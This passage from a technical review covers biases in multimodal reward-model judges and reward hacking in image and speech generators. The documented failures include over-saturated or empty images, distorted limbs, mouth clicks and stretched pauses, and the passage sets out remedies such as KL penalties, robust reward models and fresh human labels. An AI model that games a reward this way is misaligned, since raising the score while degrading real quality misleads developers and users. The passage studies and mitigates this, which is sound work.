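The strongest bias in Multimodal RewardBench 2 is towards answers that contain pictures. In some reasoning pairs, one answer has only text and the other also includes images. GPT-5 was right 88.2% of the time when annotators preferred the answer with images, but only 38.9% when they preferred the one with text alone. Gemma 3 27B was right 82% and 10% of the time, so it chose the answer with images almost regardless of which was correct. The difference for Gemini 3 Pro was about 16 points by the same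 calculation. (The paper gives 17.9, which covers only pairs where both final answers are correct.)

This failure is almost the reverse of the text shortcuts that Li, Wen and colleagues found. A judge can react to an image's presence without checking what the image contributes. *MJ1* prompted the judge to describe each image first and then check the answers' claims against its description, which raised accuracy by 1.7 points on reasoning and 3.8 points on editing. These gains are useful but small compared with the bias.

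Judges also agree with people less often when both outputs come from the same generator. On generated images, Gemini 3 Pro agreed on 79.7% of pairs from different generators but only 70.4% of pairs from the same one. The lower figure is more relevant to best-of-N and GRPO, which compare outputs from a single generator. Taking a majority vote over nine verdicts added only about one point for the GPT and Gemini models tested and nothing for Qwen3-VL.

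Even so, judges that scored higher on this benchmark were better at best-of-8 selection. With GPT-5 as the judge, the image generator FLUX rose from 73% to 79% on GenAI-Bench, and GPT-4o rose from 32% to 45% on the reasoning test EMMA. For every task and generator, the judges' benchmark accuracy correlated above 0.8 with the scores of the outputs they selected. With only seven judges, a single correlation of 0.8 is consistent with a true value anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.97, but the same pattern on four tasks makes a real relationship likely.

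### Newer judges

The judges Hu and colleagues compared all date from 2025 or earlier, and newer models are probably better. *OSReward* (2026) ranks 27 judges of agents that operate a computer, and puts Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 first, with GPT-4o in the lower half. Judging agents is a different task from judging generated images, so the ranking gives only a rough idea of how those models would do on images.

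Arena, which ranks AI models by users' votes, has trained an image reward model on more than 3 million preference pairs. Arena reports that, among scorers that rate one image at a time, its model beats the next best by more than nine points on the image generation part of Multimodal RewardBench 2. If the next best is HPSv3, at 60.2%, Arena's model scores a little over 69%, about five points below Gemini 3 Pro.

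Arena uses such models to estimate a new system's place in its rankings before enough people have voted. For systems released after April 2026, the correlation between the estimated ranking and the ranking from live votes was above 0.98. As with HPSv2, a model can rank systems almost perfectly with an accuracy of only about 69% on individual pairs.

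## What happens when a model is trained to raise the score

A benchmark tests a reward model on existing outputs. Training a generator with the reward model's scores changes its outputs, and after enough steps they may be unlike anything the reward model learned from. Reward hacking occurs when training raises the measured reward but fails to improve, or worsens, what the reward was meant to measure. Ba and colleagues describe reward hacking in image generation as scores increasing while people judge the images to be worse.

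Training on an imperfect score wastes some effort even without hacking. Suppose that

score = quality + error

where the two parts are independent and follow normal distributions with the same spread. This score ranks 75% of pairs correctly, about as well as HPSv3 does on its own dataset. When an output scores above average, half of its lead is quality and half is error, on average. Picking high-scoring outputs still improves quality, but only half as much as the scores suggest.

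Training can do much worse than this because a real reward model's errors are not random. If it scores bright colours slightly too highly, each training step makes them more common, until the images are brighter than any that people labelled and the score is an extrapolation. Faults that were rare in the labelled data can also become common. HPSv2 was 83% accurate on its own dataset but did little better than chance on the artefact pairs that Hong and colleagues collected. Training a generator on HPSv2 therefore puts almost no penalty on malformed objects.

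### Vivid colours, empty backgrounds and extra limbs

Hong and colleagues trained the image generator Janus-Pro for up to about 3,000 steps with each of three rewards: HPSv2, the object detector Grounding DINO, and ORM, a vision-language model that checks whether the image matches the prompt. Training with HPSv2 raised HPSv2 and aesthetic scores but lowered scores for showing the correct objects and matching the prompt. The images became vivid, over-saturated and unrealistic, and the scores began to collapse soon after step 1,200.

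Grounding DINO and ORM had nearly the opposite effect. Their own scores rose steadily, while human preference and image quality scores fell. The generator learned to make simple scenes centred on the requested objects. A detector doesn't score the background, so leaving it out doesn't lower the score and may make the objects easier to find. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) describes the same two patterns, with preference rewards leading to recurring styles and colours, and automatic object checks leading to missing or simplified backgrounds.

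Hong and colleagues also found distorted objects with every reward they tried, including a combination of HPSv2 and Grounding DINO. The distortions included duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head.

In the *Pref-GRPO* experiments, a different generator, FLUX.1-dev, failed much sooner. Its images became severely over-saturated around step 160, even as their HPSv2 scores kept rising. When the generator was trained with another image scorer, UnifiedReward, its images drifted towards an unnaturally dark style instead. People's tastes were the same in both cases, so the difference must come from the scorers.

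Other automatic scores did not reveal the problem with HPSv2, and a separate scorer is a poor safeguard if it has the same weakness as the reward. After that training, FLUX.1-dev's score fell from 61.30 to 58.77 on UniGenBench, which uses Gemini 2.5 Pro to check whether images contain specific details from the prompt. But its PickScore rose from 22.42 to 22.62, its ImageReward score from 1.27 to 1.34 and its aesthetic score from 6.13 to 6.20, although none of these was part of the reward.

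Sometimes reward hacking does show up in a separate score. Liu, Yang and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on their latent reward model, DiNa-LRM, and tracked PickScore without training on it. The two scores rose together at first, but later PickScore stopped improving or fell, while the DiNa-LRM reward fluctuated or levelled off. By step 780, the generator was adding people to scenes whose prompts did not mention any, and images had drifted towards animation when the prompt did not specify a style. A shorter run of 150 steps with another training method showed no obvious hacking.

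*AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) reports a similar bias after 500 steps of training with HPSv3. The reward model gave a high score to an attractive image centred on a person, even though the image did not follow the prompt. DiNa-LRM and HPSv3 have very different designs, but both were trained on the HPDv3 preference data, so the bias towards people may come from that data.

### How GRPO magnifies small differences

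GRPO can make these problems worse because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which magnifies small differences. Four images with rewards of 0.800, 0.801, 0.802 and 0.803 get advantages of about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, the same as the images with rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 in the earlier example. A reward difference of 0.001 between two images affects their advantages 200 times as much in the first group as it would in the second.

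*Pref-GRPO* calls this an illusory advantage and argues that it drives reward hacking. If the four images are about equally good, the differences in score mostly reflect noise or a small bias. Noise tends to average out over many prompts, but a bias towards saturated colours consistently rewards the more saturated images. *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026) makes the same argument and gives examples in which CLIP and a newer version of HPSv2 each give almost identical scores to different images for the same prompt. HPSv2's scores also varied less within a group than UnifiedReward's, and training with HPSv2 failed sooner. This fits the explanation, but a comparison of two scorers is weak evidence.

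Pref-GRPO replaces the scores with comparisons. A reward model compares every pair of images in the group, and each image's reward is its win rate:

win rate = comparisons won / (number of images in the group − 1)

GRPO then turns the win rates into advantages in the usual way. The paper says this helps because win rates are more spread out than scores. That reasoning is incomplete, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which removes any difference in spread. If the comparisons put four images in a strict order, their win rates are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and the advantages are again −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. The updates are no smaller than before, even if the images are almost equally good.

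Win rates limit how much an image can gain from one extreme score. Suppose four images have rewards of 0.800, 0.801, 0.802 and 0.850, and the last scores highest because it is heavily saturated. With scores, its advantage is 1.73 and the other three images have negative advantages. With win rates, its advantage is 1.34 and the second-best image also has a positive one. In a group of eight, the size used in the main experiments, the highest possible advantage is 2.65 with scores and 1.53 with win rates if the images are ranked without ties. Comparing two images directly may also give a more reliable order than scoring them separately.

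The researchers separated these two effects by converting UnifiedReward's ordinary scores into win rates, so that the reward model stayed the same.

| Training reward for FLUX.1-dev | UniGenBench | GenEval | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.30 | 62.92 | 22.42 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.62 | 67.28 | 22.88 |
| Win rates from the same scores | 64.32 | 68.13 | 22.91 |
| Win rates from direct comparisons | 69.46 | 70.53 | 23.02 |

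The conversion visibly reduced the drift towards dark images in the paper's examples but added only 0.7 points on UniGenBench. Switching to direct comparisons added another 5.1 points. The comparisons came from UnifiedReward-Think, which generates reasoning before it outputs a preference, so some of that gain probably comes from a better reward model. The study has no human ratings of the finished images.

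Comparing images in pairs also takes longer than scoring them separately. With eight images in a group, computing the rewards took 7 seconds per training step instead of 3. With 16 images, it took 22 seconds instead of 5, because the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the group size.

### Flat voices, missing endings and clicks

Speech generators exploit rewards in different ways. When Shin and colleagues rewarded their Korean model for speech that could be transcribed accurately, it made fewer errors but its voice lost much of its variation in pitch. They then added speaker similarity to the reward, hoping to make the voice less monotonous. The new reward weighted character errors at 0.5, the speech recogniser's likelihood at 0.3 and speaker similarity at 0.2.

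Speaker similarity rose, but the generator often failed to stop after finishing the text. The character error rate rose from 2.90% before any of this training to 42.63%. Shin and colleagues suggest that the generator had partly hacked the reward. Unstable training seems at least as likely, because speech that runs on adds transcription errors, which still had the largest weight in the reward. Listeners nevertheless gave this voice a higher Elo rating than the monotonous one (879 compared with 754), though both were far below the original voice.

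Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025) report the opposite failure, speech that ends too soon, in *Mitigating Hallucinations in LM-Based TTS Models via Distribution Alignment Using GFlowNets*. They wanted to reduce skipped and repeated words without an outside reward model, so they rewarded the generator for speech to which it already assigned a high probability. That probability is the product of the probabilities of the individual speech tokens, so each extra token lowers it. If each token has a probability of 0.5, a sequence of 10 tokens has a probability of about one in a thousand, and a sequence of 20 about one in a million. This probably explains why the generator learned to cut its recordings short. They made this less common by gradually raising the reward to full strength and changing the learning rate during training.

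An emotion reward can also damage speech without changing its length. *RRPO* (Wang, Gao et al., 2025) examines DiffRO, a method that trains a speech generator using a reward model that recognises emotions. DiffRO passes the reward's gradient back into the generator, and this gradient directly indicates which small changes in the speech would raise the score. The generator learned to add mouth clicks and harsh bursts on consonants such as "p" and "t", which the reward model counted as signs of emotion.

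Twenty listeners rated 50 test sentences for emotion and naturalness. Ordinary fine-tuning on emotional recordings averaged 3.52 for emotion and 3.72 for naturalness, while DiffRO averaged 3.65 for emotion and 3.61 for naturalness. DiffRO therefore scored 0.13 higher on emotion and 0.11 lower on naturalness, though the drop in naturalness is within the margin of error. If the listeners had rated only emotion, DiffRO would have looked like an improvement.

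### When the reward model rates synthetic speech above real speech

*Imitation Learning for Elder-Facing Speech Synthesis* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained a Cantonese voice to speak in a way that suits older adults. Healthcare professionals recorded 125 passages twice, once as they would speak to an older person and once in a neutral news style. The researchers used 89 of these pairs for training. Their reward model turns a recording into 128 numbers that describe its speaking style, and is trained with the Bradley-Terry loss to score the professionals' elder-facing speech above neutral or synthetic speech.

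The generator was first fine-tuned on the professionals' recordings, then trained with GRPO. The professionals had spoken slowly, and the generator exaggerated this by adding pauses and stretching the speech. Silence in an average recording rose from 5.42 to 11.51 seconds, compared with 5.43 seconds in the professionals' recordings. In one example, the reward model, which scores how closely speech resembles the professionals', gave two synthetic versions of a passage 3.496 and 3.67 but gave the real recording only 2.668.

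Eight Cantonese speakers aged 66 to 83, however, rated the voice lower after GRPO than after fine-tuning, with the average falling from 3.55 to 2.70. Their ratings fell although the training included two common safeguards, a penalty for moving away from the original generator and a separate reward for correct pronunciation. Han and colleagues combined the pronunciation reward with the other reward using a harmonic mean, which concentrates training on the weaker of the two. The share of mispronounced syllables still rose from 9.93% to 11.58%.

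### Penalties for drifting from the original model

The usual safeguard is to subtract a penalty from the reward:

objective = average reward − β × KL divergence

The KL divergence measures how far the trained generator's probabilities have moved from the original ones, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If nothing else limits training, the best solution is

new probability = original probability × exp(reward / β) / constant

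Suppose two recordings are equally good and equally likely at first, but an error in the reward model raises the score of one by 0.2. With β = 0.1, training makes that recording 7.4 times as likely as the other. With β = 0.2, it becomes 2.7 times as likely. The stronger penalty at the larger β reduces the effect of the error, but it reduces the effect of a real difference in quality just as much.

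The image experiments mostly fit this account. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* reports that the penalty slows the rise in reward, but that runs with and without it show similar hacking once they reach similar rewards. Liu, Yang and colleagues likewise found that the penalty delays hacking. The delay is useful if developers check the images and stop training in time, but as Ba and colleagues point out, early stopping doesn't remove the cause of the hacking.

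The penalty can reduce the gain in score only slightly. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) compares Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium trained on PickScore with and without it. PickScore rose from 22.34 to 23.41 without the penalty and to 23.31 with it, so the penalty reduced the gain by about 9%. ImageReward, which was not part of the reward, was slightly higher with the penalty (1.28 against 1.24), while the aesthetic score was lower (5.92 against 6.15). In *iADD* (2026), the penalty made training more robust to hacking, but the result was still not as good as that of the paper's own method, which was trained without a penalty.

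*GARDO* (2025) applies the penalty only to the outputs whose reward is most uncertain. In its experiments, penalising about 10% of outputs was enough to prevent hacking, which leaves the generator free to improve where the reward is more reliable. *GARDO* also updates the reference model during training so that the penalty does not eventually stop all progress. The method depends on recognising when a reward is uncertain, so it would not help when the reward is wrong but its estimated uncertainty is low.

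### Reward models that are harder to fool

Wang, Gao and colleagues kept DiffRO's training method and changed the reward model. They fine-tuned it on 10,000 recordings with emotion labels from people, using three techniques to make it less sensitive to small changes in the sound:

- Label smoothing replaces a label of 100% "angry" with 92% "angry" and 2% for each of the other four emotions, which discourages extreme confidence.
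- Mixing lays part of one recording over another and blends their labels according to the length and loudness of the added part. A short click should then have little effect on the predicted emotion.
- Adversarial training changes the model's internal vectors in the direction that most increases its error, then trains it to give the right answer anyway.

The voice trained with this reward model scored 3.78 for emotion and 3.81 for naturalness, compared with DiffRO's 3.65 and 3.61. It scored higher than DiffRO on both the quality the reward was meant to raise and the one that had been damaged.

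Mixing seems to matter most. On one Mandarin test of emotion recognition, the reward model's accuracy rose from 64.4% to 72.8% with label smoothing, and to 82.3% when mixing was added. Adding adversarial training lowered it slightly to 81.7%, but raised accuracy on a more varied test from 52.7% to 54.8%. These results measure how well the reward model recognises emotions in existing recordings. Wang, Gao and colleagues did not train a separate voice with each technique, and some of the improvement may come from the new labels.

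A similar idea can reduce the incentive for vivid colours. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes Arena's image reward model, which was trained on about 5 million votes. During training, the researchers randomly changed each image's brightness, contrast and saturation and added noise. This should make the score depend less on those properties, so a generator gains less by exaggerating them. However, a score that is unaffected by saturation cannot penalise over-saturation.

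### Adding rewards for what went wrong

Developers can also add a reward for whatever training has damaged. The simplest way is to combine two existing scores, but this may not be enough. When *Pref-GRPO* trained FLUX.1-dev on HPSv2 alone, its UniGenBench score fell from 61.30 to 58.77. With CLIP similarity added, the model scored 61.81, barely above where it started. Over-saturation became less severe but did not disappear. CLIP similarity measures how well an image fits its prompt, and an over-saturated image can still fit.

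Hong and colleagues targeted the missing quality more directly by adding their ArtifactReward score. The table shows results for the 7-billion-parameter Janus-Pro on WISE, a test in which GPT-4o judges how well images fit their prompts and how realistic and attractive they are.

| Training reward | Fit to prompt | Realism | Aesthetic quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.434 | 0.547 | 0.553 |
| HPSv2 | 0.416 | 0.475 | 0.653 |
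| HPSv2 and ArtifactReward | 0.426 | 0.661 | 0.582 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.445 | 0.517 | 0.544 |
| Grounding DINO and ArtifactReward | 0.447 | 0.630 | 0.547 |
| HPSv2 and Grounding DINO | 0.478 | 0.570 | 0.676 |
| All three | 0.478 | 0.647 | 0.588 |

Training with HPSv2 alone made the images more attractive but less realistic and less faithful to the prompt. Adding ArtifactReward raised realism in every case, but it lowered aesthetic quality by 0.07 to 0.09 when HPSv2 was part of the reward. Hong and colleagues attribute this drop to less exaggerated colour. The gain in realism may justify the loss, but GPT-4o judged the images, and Hong and colleagues did not test whether people agree with its judgments.

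Results differed for the smaller Janus-Pro, where training on HPSv2 alone improved all three measures, including realism, which rose from 0.355 to 0.452. A weak generator has more room for real improvement, so it can learn to exploit a reward and still end up better than it started. ArtifactReward raised realism further, to 0.576.

ArtifactReward also fails in about a fifth of the test pairs, where it scored the flawed image higher, and longer training might make those kinds of flaws more common. Arena combines two preference scores, a reward for including what the prompt requests, a reward for leaving out unwanted additions, and a penalty for the forms of reward hacking already observed. This penalty only covers known problems, so someone has to keep looking for new ones.

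Speech developers have made similar additions. *Evaluating and Rewarding LALMs for Expressive Role-Play TTS via Mean Continuation Log-Probability* (2026) reports that rewarding style alone often harms the content, while rewarding content alone usually produces flat speech. Its combined reward falls to zero when character errors pass a threshold, to prevent what the researchers call "expressive gibberish". *EmphTTS* (2026) cites the loss of pitch variation that Shin and colleagues found, and adds a reward for emphasis.

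*Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS* (2026) uses separate rewards for content, duration, diversity and prosody. The duration reward penalizes recordings of unusual length, which could discourage both speech that does not stop and speech that ends too soon. The developers left dialects and requests for particular styles out of the first stage of training because the basic reward could not measure them. They added dialects later, with a reward for dialect accuracy. Leaving out such requests has little downside and avoids training a voice on qualities that the reward does not measure.

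### New comparisons during training

All of these remedies rely on a reward model that stays fixed while the generator changes. Shin and colleagues instead collected new human comparisons in every round of training, so the labels always concerned the generator's current faults. In each round, the generator produced new recordings, people labelled 200 pairs, and the researchers trained the generator directly on those pairs with DPO.

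| Korean voice | Character error rate (%) | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.90 | 1150 |
| GRPO on transcription | 2.20 | 754 |
| Human comparisons, round 1 | 5.80 | 1097 |
| Human comparisons, round 2 | 3.60 | 1190 |
| Human comparisons, round 3 | 3.30 | 1064 |

Every round of training on human comparisons produced a voice that listeners liked far more than the one trained on transcription. The evidence that this training improved on the original voice is much weaker. Only round 2 was rated higher than the original, and its 40-point lead means listeners would choose it about 56% of the time. With roughly 130 votes per voice, that lead could be chance. The rating fell in round 3. Shin and colleagues suggest that later pairs were less informative because the two recordings had become more alike. More rounds are therefore not always better, and each one needs new labels and a listening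 test.

Han and colleagues updated the reward model without new human labels. After each round of GRPO, they took recordings the generator had made during training, excluding those with the most extreme rewards or too many pronunciation errors. They labelled the rest as better than neutral speech but worse than the professionals' recordings, then retrained the reward model. This corrects the reward model's error of scoring exaggerated speech above real speech. After five rounds, silence had fallen from 11.51 to 5.95 seconds and the listeners' average rating had recovered from 2.70 to 3.54.

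That only restored the rating to its pre-GRPO level of 3.55. The improvement came in a second stage, which added 5,000 sentences without matching recordings. The researchers grouped the generator's recordings of these sentences by pronunciation errors, ranked each group by the reward model's own scores, and retrained the reward model on the rankings. After another round of GRPO, the average rating was 3.78 and the share of mispronounced syllables was 7.54%. The rating was significantly higher than those of the other synthetic voices, although it came from only eight listeners and 10 recordings per voice.

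The method saves older adults from long listening sessions, but it assumes that real recordings are always better than synthetic ones. The listening test casts doubt on this, since the professionals' recordings averaged only 3.45, below the final synthetic voice. Once listeners prefer a generator's recordings to its examples, labelling those recordings as worse will train it towards speech that listeners like less. Only new human judgments can show when this has happened.
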